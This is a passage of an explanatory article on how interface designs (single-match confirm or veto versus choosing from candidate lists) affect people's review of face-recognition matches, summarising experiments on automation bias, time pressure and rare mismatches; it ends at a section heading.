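# Confirming One Machine Match or Choosing Among Several: How Interface Design Affects Human Review of AI Identification

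## How does a machine match reach a human reviewer, and what can the reviewer be asked to do?

In human review of AI identification, a person checks a computer's proposal that two faces, fingerprints or records belong to the same individual. Police forces, border agencies and passport offices rely on this review because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person and a missed match can let an impostor through. The screen layout determines what the reviewer can do. Some systems show one proposed match, which the reviewer accepts or rejects. Others show several candidates, and the reviewer picks one or answers that none matches. Most research on the choice between these layouts concerns faces, and most of the vocabulary comes from face recognition.

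### From photograph to proposed match

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face, and computes a similarity score for any two templates. Developers train it on large collections of labelled photographs until two pictures of the same person tend to score high and pictures of different people low. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes two uses of that score.

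In *one-to-one verification*, software checks whether a person is who they claim to be. At a passport gate, for example, it compares a live image of the traveller with the passport photograph and declares a match if the similarity score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen. The software can make a *false match* by matching images of two different people, or a *missed match* by failing to match two images of the same person.

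*One-to-many search* begins without a claimed identity. Suppose a shop's CCTV camera films a thief and the police extract a still, called the *probe*. The software compares the probe with every entry in a database (the *gallery*), say one million custody photographs, and sorts the entries by similarity score. The most similar entries form the *candidate list*. Depending on the settings, the search may return no candidates, one or a long list.

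Search is harder than verification because every photograph in the gallery is another chance of a false match. A threshold that lets through one non-matching pair in 100,000 would return about ten wrong people per search of a million custody photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of these algorithms, therefore measures errors per search. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the false positive rate as the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that return somebody at or above the threshold. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right entry at or above the threshold.

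Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Operators usually choose the false positive rate they will accept, sometimes just to limit how many candidates reach their reviewers. Each developer scores similarity on its own scale, and NIST warns against treating a score as the probability of a match. A score of 0.92 does not mean that the match has a 92% chance of being right. FAS describes a test in which a badly chosen threshold led to false matches. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition at its default setting of 80%, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work.

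### Live alerts and searches after the event

A live watchlist system runs a search for every face that passes a camera. Almost none of those people are on the watchlist, so the threshold has to be high enough that the system rarely raises an alert. When a score crosses the threshold, the reviewer typically sees one pair of faces and has little time to decide, because the person is walking away.

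A retrospective search, made after the event, has no such deadline. NIST considers it the proper use for a ranked list with no threshold, because people will judge the candidates. Without a threshold, the software always returns its best candidates, however weak, so a full list is not evidence that the thief is in the database. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an account of the NIST tests by the software vendor Neurotechnology, describes how the reviewer must find the true match if it is listed and otherwise reject every candidate. Researchers call these situations *target-present* and *target-absent*, and the reviewer does not know which one applies.

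Real candidate lists can be very long. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) use court documents to reconstruct the search in a Michigan theft investigation that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. The gallery held about 49 million images. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates for a poor-quality still, and an expired driving licence photograph of Williams ranked ninth on one of the lists. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. An analyst chose the expired photograph as the investigative lead.

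### Confirm, veto and selection

Go back to the shop thief, and suppose that the search of the custody photographs has finished.

In a *confirm design*, the reviewer sees the CCTV still beside the top-scoring custody photograph and decides whether they show the same person. The investigating officer receives a name only after the reviewer says yes.

A *veto design* can use the same two pictures, but the name goes to the officer after, say, ten minutes unless the reviewer stops it. Confirm and veto designs are both forms of *single-match review*. They differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing, which human-factors engineers class as a difference in the level of automation.

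In a *selection design*, the reviewer sees several custody photographs, such as the eight with the highest scores, and either picks one or answers that none matches.

| Design | If the reviewer does nothing | How a false match gets through | How a true match gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | No name goes forward | The reviewer says yes to the wrong person | The reviewer says no to the right person, or never answers |
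| Veto | The name goes forward | The reviewer misjudges the wrong person, or never looks | The reviewer stops the right person |
| Selection | No name goes forward | The reviewer picks a wrong face, whether or not the right one is on the list | The right face is on the list and the reviewer picks another, or picks none |

All three designs also miss the thief if the software never shows his photograph, which is more likely when it shows only one candidate. If his picture ranks fourth, the best a reviewer in single-match review can do is reject the top candidate, and the search ends without a name. A reviewer with eight candidates can still find him, but the other seven are strangers whom the software scored as similar to the thief. A wrong pick from a target-present list both accuses the wrong person and misses the thief.

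Agencies can use both designs in sequence, with selection followed by confirmation. Merino and colleagues mention that a second examiner could compare the probe directly with the lead the first examiner chose, without seeing the rest of the list.

### How well people match unfamiliar faces

People are extremely good at matching faces they know, which may be why they overrate their ability with strangers. The standard measure is the Glasgow Face Matching Test, in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person. Its conditions are favorable, with clear frontal pictures and both photographs of a matching pair taken in the same session on different cameras. Merino and colleagues report that 300 untrained people averaged 89.9% correct on the full version. The norm for the short version is 81.3%, so an error rate of roughly 10 to 20% is a fair baseline for good photographs. Accuracy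 fell to 66% on the Kent Face Matching Test, which pairs a passport-style picture with a less controlled one taken months earlier or later. Guessing would give 50%.

Passport officers make errors in face matching despite their training and experience. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. Students came to the officers' desks with cards showing a code. The officer typed in the code and had ten seconds to compare the student with the photograph that appeared. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. The test was easier than the real job because the valid photographs were only days old and the researchers had to find each "impostor" among 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real fraudster can look for a close double.

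On the short Glasgow test, the officers scored 79.2%, which was not significantly different from the general public's score. Years of service did not predict performance on any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest this is because officers seldom find out whether their decisions were right. Individual scores varied widely, with some officers making no errors and others scoring below 70%.

The low resolution of CCTV images makes the comparison even harder. When Merino and colleagues shrank one picture of each pair until only ten pixels separated the pupils, untrained volunteers' accuracy dropped to 50.7%, and at five pixels it was 35.9%. Their reported confidence stayed at 77% and 70.7%. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Norell and colleagues in which forensic experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best images to 45–54% on the worst.

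### Sensitivity, criterion and the worth of a "yes"

An overall percentage of correct answers does not show what kind of mistake a reviewer makes. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates *sensitivity*, which is how well a person tells matching pairs from non-matching ones, from the *criterion*, which is how much similarity that person requires before saying "match". A reviewer who becomes more cautious accepts fewer false matches but also fewer true ones, without getting better at telling them apart. An interface can also shift the criterion without changing sensitivity, so a drop in false matches alone does not prove that a design has made reviewers better at telling matches from non-matches.

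The usual measures need two numbers: *H*, the share of matching pairs that the reviewer accepts, and *F*, the share of non-matching pairs that the reviewer accepts. With *z* as the function that converts a proportion into a distance on the standard normal curve,

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. A positive c means a strict reviewer and a negative c a lenient one. For the passport officers at their desks, H was 0.94 and F was 0.14, which gives a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about −0.2, slightly lenient. White and colleagues also ran a photo-to-photo test with older and less uniform pictures. Officers and students together got 70.9% of matching pairs and 89.4% of non-matching pairs right, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about +0.3. These values are rough because they are calculated from group averages. The harder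 pictures went with lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, meaning that people were more inclined to conclude that two different-looking photographs showed two people.

An investigator needs to know how far to trust a "yes", which neither measure shows. The relevant measure is the *positive predictive value*, the share of accepted matches that are true. It depends heavily on *prevalence*, here the proportion of true matches among the pairs that reach the reviewer. If half the pairs were true matches, a reviewer with the passport officers' error rates would have a positive predictive value of 87%.

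The same reviewer might instead check alerts from a live camera. If 10,000 people walk past, five of them on the watchlist, and the software catches all five with a false positive rate of 0.3%, it also flags about 30 people who are not on it, so only 14% of alerts are correct. On average, the reviewer would accept 4.7 of the five true alerts and 4.2 of the 30 false ones. Review would therefore raise the positive predictive value from 14% to 53%, but almost half of the people the reviewer confirmed would still not be on the watchlist.

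### What accurate algorithms leave to the reviewer

Even that figure is probably generous, because it assumes that false alerts are no harder to judge than the impostors in Sydney. Current algorithms make this unlikely. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale in latest NIST FRTE* gives NIST's results for a leading algorithm from Idemia Public Security. In searches of a mugshot gallery with frontal mugshots, it missed 0.05% of the people who were in the gallery. The miss rate rose to 0.55% for webcam pictures, 4.74% for kiosk pictures and 7.50% for faces in profile. The article also gives a miss rate of 1.11% for a gallery of 12 million people at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but doesn't explain why this differs from the 0.05% figure. The ranking changes quickly. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*,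 reported in September that the little-known developer TrueSight Laboratories had suddenly placed high in the one-to-many rankings.

One-to-one verification is similarly accurate on clean pictures. According to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, four developers share the lowest miss rate of 0.20% on mugshots, at a setting that allows one false match in 100,000.

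On clear frontal photographs, the software makes far fewer errors than the people who check it. But it fails on old, blurred or badly angled pictures, and reviewers tend to fail on them too. Search also selects for difficult comparisons, because the wrong faces on a candidate list are the closest lookalikes in a gallery of perhaps millions. These are much harder to rule out than impostors drawn from 17 students. FAS concludes that a human check is not a sufficient safeguard, because the machine errs on difficult cases that people may be unable to correct.

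That conclusion needs qualifying because people and algorithms do not fail on all the same pairs. Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, gave the same pairs to two algorithms and to paid volunteers who did not see the algorithms' answers. The volunteers rarely mistook two different people for the same person. They also did better on pairs that only one algorithm got wrong than on pairs that both got wrong. Some machine errors are therefore easy for a person to spot, such as a match between two people of visibly different sex or ethnicity. However, the test set covered only 600 people, and a gallery that small contains few close lookalikes.

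Unlike those volunteers, a reviewer sees a machine's answer, which can lead to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated output and neglect information that contradicts it. (Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues also describe the opposite, algorithm aversion, an overly negative view of an algorithm that grows when users see it make mistakes.) Automation bias can lead to *deference*, in which reviewers follow the machine's answer even though their own comparison would have given a better one. But a reviewer may also accept a false match because the two faces are so alike that the same person would have called them a match without any prompting. That error comes from the limits of human face matching, and a screen that only discourages trust in the machine will not remove it. To tell the two kinds of error apart, an experimenter has to know how people judge the same pairs without a machine's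 answer.

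## How well do people catch a wrong match when shown only one?

Several research groups have made that comparison with a simple task. A person sees two photographs of unfamiliar faces with a computer's verdict, "same" or "different", and then decides whether they show one person or two. This differs somewhat from real single-match review, because a reviewer in a confirm or veto design sees only pairs that the computer has called a match, whereas in most of the experiments about half the pairs are labelled "different". The pairs that show two different people but are labelled "same" test how well people catch false matches.

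### The pull of an unreliable label

In an early experiment, reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann showed people face pairs with labels from a made-up recognition system. The labels were right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on the remaining 20%. People were more accurate with correct labels than with wrong or unresolved ones, even when told to ignore the labels. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues add in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) that after a round in which every label was correct and people got feedback on their answers, they relied on the labels more and made more errors once wrong labels appeared. But Carragher and Hancock point out in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022) that Fysh and Bindemann did not measure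 how the same people performed without labels. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people would have done better with no label.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) added a group that saw no labels. The researchers gave a paper test to 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. They used a commercial algorithm to pick 12 pairs of strangers who were hard to tell apart. Some volunteers read that the labels were a computer's judgments, and others read that they were a person's. The labels were fictitious and right only half the time. Each pair was labeled "same" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so a difference between their answers had to come from the label.

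When a pair showed two different people, volunteers wrongly accepted it as a match 25% of the time if it was labeled "same", 17% if it was labeled "different" and 19% if it had no label. They accepted true matches 72% of the time with a "same" label, 66% with a "different" label and 70% with no label. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the labels were right half the time and so helped as often as they hurt.

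When asked whether they trusted the source to identify a person, 18% of volunteers said no to a human and 8% said no to a computer, but labels from the two sources influenced them about equally. Switching the label from "different" to "same" raised false acceptances by 8.3 percentage points when it supposedly came from a person and by 8.7 points when it supposedly came from a computer. "Automation bias" may therefore be too narrow a name for this effect. A second examiner who knows what the first one decided would presumably be influenced in much the same way.

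Labels moved the average rating by 0.39 of a step on Howard and colleagues' seven-point certainty scale, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the 12 pairs. Howard and colleagues write that labels moved judgements by a full step, but this describes a shift in the middle of the scale, around "I am not sure".

The machine's label influences people more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the test on tablets with 150 people and, for some participants, drew a digital mask over one face in each pair. The labels were again random. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised false acceptances from 16% to 21% without masks and from 13% to 33% with them. People did not notice that masks made them worse at the task, since their average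 certainty was the same with and without masks.

### Does a label change what people see or what they demand?

Fysh and Bindemann thought that labels might draw attention away from the faces, which should lower sensitivity. Alternatively, people might look just as carefully but use a more lenient criterion when the label is "same" and a stricter one when it is "different".

Howard and colleagues found evidence for the change of criterion:

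| Label | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap, while those for the criterion under "same" and "different" do not. In Barragan and colleagues' data, the two criteria differed by 0.21 without masks and 0.45 with them. There may also have been some loss of sensitivity in their study, since d′ among people who saw masked faces was 1.19 under "different" and 0.67 under "same". Those intervals overlap too, but they are wide because the group had only 50 people.

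In a confirm design, every proposal acts as the label "same", so it always shifts the reviewer toward accepting. The reviewer accepts a few more true matches and also more false ones. With equal numbers of true and false matches, Howard and colleagues' acceptance rates imply that 79% of accepted matches would be true without a label and 74% with the label "same". A match accepted by both the machine and a reviewer who saw its proposal would then be less reliable than one accepted by an unprompted reviewer alone. This calculation ignores the machine's verdict as evidence, and in this experiment the verdict provided none. Real algorithms are far more accurate, and an accurate label can improve a person's decisions even if it works through the same shift.

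### What happens when the algorithm is usually right?

Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with a computer's verdict on screen, except for a control group, who judged all 168 alone. Half the pairs were matches. The researchers simulated the computer's verdicts, basing them on a real neural network. That network got all 168 pairs right, so in the first four experiments they created errors by reversing its verdicts on the pairs closest to its decision threshold.

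The experiments differed in how accurate the simulated system was, what participants knew about it and which pairs it got wrong:

| Simulated system | People alone | People with its verdict | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, accuracy stated | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Verdict and similarity score, accuracy stated | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Good system, accuracy stated | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
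| Good system, accuracy not stated | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% |
| Poor system, accuracy stated | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
| Poor system, accuracy not stated | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% |
| Errors on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% |

A good system raised average accuracy by roughly seven to ten percentage points. The control groups did not improve, so practice does not explain the gain. But people with a good system always did worse than the system alone. In the first experiment, they got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the system got two wrong, so in at least 12 of those 14 errors a person overruled a correct verdict.

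People also accepted wrong labels. In the same experiment, a wrong label lowered accuracy by about 5 points on matching pairs and 15 points on non-matching ones, compared with people's unaided judgments of those pairs. The 15-point drop is the experiment's closest measure of how much people defer to a false match, but it is based on only two face pairs, and each participant saw only one of them with the wrong label.

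How can people follow the system too little and too much at once? A rough calculation shows that one habit would produce both. Sensitivity in the first experiment rose from 1.67 to 2.34 with the system's help. Suppose that people saw the faces no better than before, and that each label simply moved their criterion by 0.36 in its own direction. With labels that are right 97.6% of the time, that shift alone raises measured sensitivity from 1.67 to 2.34. It also lowers accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs by about 12 points, close to the average drop of 10 that Carragher and Hancock observed. (The calculation uses group averages and ignores people's general lean towards answering "different".)

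On this account, reviewers give the algorithm's label the same moderate weight for every pair. That is too little to stop them overruling correct labels on pairs they misperceive, but enough to push some borderline judgements the wrong way. Their measured sensitivity improves because the label adds information, without making them any better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes.

Carragher and Hancock's last experiment tested whether people could catch errors that should have been easy to spot. For one group, the system erred only on pairs that between 89% and 99% of people had judged correctly without help. The researchers expected this group to outperform the system, since participants needed only to correct the obvious errors and follow the system's other verdicts. Participants got 82.9% right, against the system's 90.5%. Wrong labels reduced accuracy on these easy pairs, though by less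 than they reduced it on hard pairs for the group whose system made errors there. Since most people can judge the easy pairs on their own, the lost accuracy is due to deference to the system and not just the limits of human face matching.

To gauge how often a real algorithm would err on pairs that people find easy, Carragher and Hancock compared 383 people's accuracy on each pair with the network's similarity score. On matching pairs the two were fairly closely related (a correlation of 0.56), so people tended to be less accurate on pairs the network scored as less similar. On non-matching pairs the relation was weak (−0.27). A person's second opinion can therefore help more with false matches than with missed ones, if the person does not defer to the machine's label.

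Kokje and colleagues tested people with real errors made by Facenet, an openly available algorithm that was 92.9% accurate on the study's pictures. In the first of three experiments, 94 students in Germany judged 192 pairs, including a quarter of the pairs without help. The students did 19.3% better when Facenet was right than when it was wrong, and when it was wrong they did worse than their own unaided average. Overall, they did better with Facenet than without it, but as a group they did not outperform it.

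Deference probably doesn't explain all of that 19.3% gap, because the pairs that Facenet got wrong may also be hard for people. Half of the pictures showed Arab men and half showed white men, but 11 of Facenet's 14 errors were on Arab faces. Most of the students were white, and people are generally worse at matching faces of an ethnicity other than their own. Carragher and Hancock avoided this problem by comparing responses to the same pairs with and without the wrong label, though this meant using artificial errors.

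### Stated accuracy and similarity scores

In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, telling reviewers how accurate the algorithm was made no significant difference. People who knew that their system was 92.9% accurate gained about as much from it as people who had only heard that it was right on "most" trials. The system that was right 54.8% of the time did no harm, even when participants did not know how poor it was. They apparently worked this out during the task, which is feasible when 38 of 84 verdicts are wrong. Reviewers have very little to learn from when only two of 84 are wrong.

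Kokje and colleagues gave students equally accurate Facenet predictions throughout, but presented them as the work of different systems that were 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Students did significantly better than without help in the 95% and unknown conditions, while their improvement in the 70% condition narrowly missed significance. The three conditions did not differ significantly from one another. Students showed some tendency to accept wrong predictions from the "95%" system and reject correct ones from the "70%" system, as would be expected if a stated accuracy changes how much people rely on a system overall without helping them spot its errors.

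In a second study, with 497 people, Barragan and colleagues did find an effect. They told people judging masked faces that the algorithm was 65% or 95% accurate, and concluded that knowing about possible errors reduced the extra influence that masks had given the algorithm's labels. The labels were random, so any reduction in reliance on them was an improvement. With an accurate algorithm, the same warning might also lead people to overrule more correct labels.

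Unlike a general accuracy figure, a similarity score varies from pair to pair, so reviewers could use it to decide which pairs need extra care. An algorithm is most likely to be wrong when the score is close to its threshold. Carragher and Hancock tested whether seeing the scores helped people in their second experiment. The threshold was 0.50, and the two wrong verdicts had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to it than the score of any correct verdict. People who saw the scores did slightly better than those who saw only the verdicts, but the difference was not significant.

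In their third experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed 75 Prolific participants Facenet's decision on every pair and added a percentage similarity on half of them. Participants scored 1.13% higher with the percentages, and all of the gain came from pairs on which Facenet was right. When Facenet was wrong, they did slightly but not significantly worse with the percentages than without them. They were also more certain of their answers when they saw the percentages. The percentages for Facenet's errors tended to cluster near its threshold, so they could have alerted participants to possible mistakes, but people seem to have read them mainly as support for Facenet's decision.

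### Time pressure

Participants in the studies so far could look for as long as they liked, but a border officer or a reviewer of live alerts cannot. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 adults in the United States difficult face pairs for two, five or ten seconds. Participants first answered alone, then saw the answer of a simulated system that was 92.3% accurate, then gave a final answer.

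The verdict raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The gain was significantly larger with two seconds of viewing than with ten, and final accuracy was similar, at 77.6% and 79.8% respectively. People reversed their first answer on 17.7% of two-second trials and 14.8% of ten-second trials. When the verdict was correct, then, relying on it more made up for most of the accuracy lost to shorter viewing.

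The effect of viewing time is less clear when the system's verdict was wrong. In those cases, people's accuracy fell from their first answer to their final one by 44% of its starting value after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. Hua and colleagues had predicted that people under more pressure would endorse more errors, but the differences were not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, one of them a false match, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

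When the system was wrong, people were more likely to switch to its answer if they were less confident in their first answer. They switched 33% of the time if they had been guessing, 15% if they had answered "probably" and 7% if they had answered "definitely". Deferring when unsure makes sense if the machine is usually better, but it offers little protection against lookalikes, because reviewers tend to be unsure about pairs that look almost like a match.

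The experiment may have increased reliance on the verdict because the photographs had disappeared by the time it came up, so people could not check it against the faces. An officer with a traveller at the desk can usually look again.

### Why rare false matches get through

Most face-matching tests contain as many non-matching pairs as matching ones, but at a passport desk nearly everybody is carrying their own passport. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger (2014) in which people worked without a machine. They missed about 25% of non-matching pairs when these made up half of the test and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth.

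Signal detection theory gives a reason why even a conscientious reviewer would drift this way. If all errors count equally, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln(share of non-matching pairs ÷ share of matching pairs) ÷ d′

When matching and non-matching pairs are equally common, a criterion of zero gives the highest overall accuracy. When only 10% of pairs are non-matching, the best criterion is about −1.3, assuming the d′ of 1.67 that Carragher and Hancock's participants had on their own. A reviewer using that criterion judges 92% of all pairs correctly, compared with 80% at a criterion of zero, but accepts 68% of the false matches along with 98% of the true ones. An employer who judges reviewers by overall accuracy is in effect asking them to let most impostors through. Within this model, the only remedy is to count a missed impostor as much worse than a wrongly delayed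 traveller.

A machine that keeps returning "match" could strengthen the drift. Mueller and colleagues tested this with 160 pairs of male faces, 16 of them non-matching. They told their participants, who were from London, that 10% of the pairs did not match. Participants judged each pair first without help and then again with help from a real algorithm. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Sensitivity improved by about the same amount in both groups. However, the group that saw only the verdicts leaned more towards "match" and so made more errors on the non-matching pairs. This tendency appeared within the first 40 trials, and it affected the answers people gave before they saw the machine's verdict on that pair.

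Mueller and colleagues conclude that agencies should show reviewers a score, but their comparison group complicates the explanation. A further 111 people judged the same faces without hearing of any algorithm, and their criterion was not significantly different from that of the group shown only verdicts. Perhaps both groups leaned toward answering "match" because non-matching pairs were rare, and the scores reduced that tendency by reminding people that some matches were doubtful. Either way, the result seems to conflict with Kokje and colleagues' finding that scores did not help when the verdict was wrong. Mueller and colleagues showed a score alone, while Kokje and colleagues showed it next to a verdict, and people may think harder about a number when no verdict comes with it. Mueller and colleagues also did not test whether people catch false matches, because their algorithm made no errors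 on these faces. Even so, none of the participants scored 100%.

Kokje and colleagues' second experiment compared different rates of non-matching pairs. Seventy-eight Prolific participants judged blocks of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were non-matching, without knowing the rates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, but people leaned clearly towards "match" when non-matching pairs were rare. This fits earlier work without machines, which found a shift towards "match" more consistently than a loss of accuracy. Kokje and colleagues suggest that Papesh and Goldinger found a loss of accuracy because they gave people feedback on their answers, whereas two other experiments without feedback found none.

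But the experiment provides little evidence about how well people catch false matches. A block with 5% non-matching pairs had two such pairs, and only one was wrongly labeled "match." The blocks also used different faces, so one unusually easy or hard pair could change the result.

Real errors at a border gate would be much rarer still. Carragher and Hancock cite a European Border and Coast Guard Agency requirement that automated gates falsely accept fewer than 0.1% of non-matching pairs. If one traveller in 1,000 used somebody else's passport, a gate at that limit would wrongly accept about one person per million travellers. No laboratory task has errors this rare, and Fysh and Bindemann's result suggests that a long run of correct verdicts makes the next wrong one harder to catch. Live watchlists, in contrast, can produce mostly false alerts even with a good algorithm. By the same reasoning,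 reviewers who reject most alerts would become too strict and dismiss true matches.

### People who beat the algorithm

Group averages hide large differences between individuals. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 40 of the 94 students scored higher than Facenet when its accuracy was unknown, 31 when they believed it was 70% accurate and 30 when they believed it was 95% accurate. In the third experiment, 26 of 75 people scored higher than Facenet when they saw only its verdicts, and 33 did when they also saw similarity scores.

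These counts are less impressive than they look. Thirty of the students also scored above Facenet's accuracy without its help, so teamwork may not explain most of the successes. The pictures were easy enough that the best people scored near the maximum anyway. Luck also plays a part. When the machine gives three wrong verdicts in a block of 40 pairs, a person has to get at least 38 right to beat it, and someone whose true accuracy is 90% will do that about one time in five.

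In the second experiment, the number of people who beat Facenet rose from 13 of 78 when half the pairs were non-matching to 29 of 78 when only 5% were. Such a count can be misleading, because anyone who answered "match" to every pair in the 5% block would have scored 95% and beaten Facenet without catching any false matches.

People who are better at matching faces seem to gain more from a machine's help, though the evidence depends on how the gain is measured. Carragher and Hancock found no relation between people's unaided sensitivity and how much it rose when they saw the system's verdict. But people who start high have less room to improve, so Mueller and colleagues measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement. On that measure, people who were more accurate alone also gained more (a correlation of 0.37). In a 2024 study by Carragher and colleagues, which Kokje and colleagues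 describe, participants who equalled or beat the algorithm with its help had already been better than the others without it.

Such people are worth looking for among professional reviewers, but these experiments did not set out to recruit professionals. Apart from the students in Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, the participants whose recruitment is described above were paid volunteers from the general public, and they faced no penalty for a wrong answer. The Sydney passport officers' ordinary scores suggest that professionals would often misjudge the same faces. None of these experiments tested whether years of working with one algorithm would make professionals better at recognising its mistakes or just more used to agreeing with it.

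## How well do people choose from a list of candidates?

Choosing from a list takes one more step than judging a single pair, because the reviewer has to find the best candidate before deciding whether it is good enough. Some passport office staff do this every day, using candidate lists to catch people who apply for a second passport under a false name.

### Eight faces from a passport system

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues recreated the Australian Passport Office's fraud check. Commercial software took the photograph from a real application, searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with a photograph from the applicant's previous application. The applicant's two photographs were almost ten years apart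 on average for adults, and about six for children and adolescents. The researchers also shuffled the eight faces so that position gave no clue to the match.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit. They got 45.1% right when the applicant was an adult in their forties, 41.1% when the applicant was aged 14 to 22, and 39.0% when the applicant was a child aged 6 to 13. Someone who answered "none" to every list would have scored higher, at 50%, without catching any frauds.

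Target-absent and target-present lists need separate scores. White and colleagues found similar error rates on the two kinds of list, which means people picked an unrelated person on roughly half of the target-absent lists. This error is more dangerous than picking a filler from a police lineup, because the police already know the filler is innocent, while anyone on a candidate list can become a suspect.

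The students did worse with children than with adults only on target-present lists, where they more often answered "none" or picked a wrong face when the applicant was a child. This may be because a child's face changes so much in six years, which wouldn't matter on target-absent lists because they contain no earlier photograph of the applicant.

The second experiment compared 48 untrained people with 24 passport officers who checked candidate lists as part of their daily work, and with seven specialist facial examiners who investigated suspected fraud. Everyone had 18 seconds per list. The untrained group got 47.6% right, the passport officers 48.1% and the examiners 69.1%. The officers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and staff with their duties checked about 60 lists a day, but this experience gave them no measurable advantage over the untrained group.

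The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. On target-absent lists, their error rate was about 25 percentage points lower than the other participants'. On target-present lists, they picked a wrong face about 20 points less often and the right one about 18 points more often, and they answered "none" as often as everyone else. A stricter criterion would have reduced their correct picks too, so it can't explain this pattern. White and colleagues suggest that examiners are particularly good at noticing differences between faces.

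The source of that skill is less clear. There were only seven examiners, and the office had no formal selection test for them. They may have stayed in the job because they were naturally good at it, or learned from working alongside other specialists and discussing their decisions. Time in the job did not predict accuracy in either group of staff, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

White and colleagues conclude that human error could cut accuracy to half of what the software achieves in benchmark tests. Their test differed from the real job in a way that affects this estimate. The researchers inserted the earlier photograph whether or not the software would have found it, so some lists that included the right person may have been harder than any that staff see at work. This probably affected a minority of lists, because the same software had put the right person in the top eight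 in about 90% of searches in a NIST test.

The other difference is how common matches are. White and colleagues cite a report that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, whereas half of the lists in their test contained a match. An officer who picked somebody on half of all lists without a match would flag about 30 innocent applicants a day. Officers at work presumably answer "none" much more readily than they did in the test, which protects innocent applicants but probably also makes officers miss more of the rare frauds.

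### Why the wrong faces look so alike

White and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Bruce and colleagues (1999), in which people looked for a face among ten photographs and made errors on 30% of trials. Bruce and colleagues used pictures taken only minutes apart, which made a true match easier to recognise. But this cannot explain why people made so many more errors on White and colleagues' target-absent lists, which contained no true match. The likelier cause is that the wrong faces on those lists looked more like the target, because the passport software could pick the eight closest out of a million, while people had selected the lookalikes in the earlier experiment from a much smaller collection.

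A larger gallery reduces the software's accuracy much less than the reviewer's. White and colleagues note that in NIST's tests, gallery size typically had only a modest effect on how often algorithms returned the right person.

Closer lookalikes may also explain an unexpected result in the passport study. People usually match faces of their own ethnicity better, yet accuracy in this test was higher for non-white applicants (52.3%) than for white ones (48.1%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so a search for a white applicant draws on a bigger pool and may return closer lookalikes. White and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation because they had not planned the comparison. The software may also have been better at finding lookalikes for white faces.

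The passport software predates the neural networks that now dominate face recognition. Noyes and Hill warn in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching* that newer algorithms may return several faces that closely resemble both the probe and one another, which would make the reviewer's choice even harder.

Faces that an algorithm scores as similar do not always look similar to people. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, the algorithm's score was only weakly related to how often people misjudged a non-matching pair. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of single pairs, compared false matches made at three settings of the false positive rate. Reviewers most often rejected pairs with complete certainty at the lowest rate, even though only the highest-scoring pairs of different people are matched at that setting.

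### Longer lists

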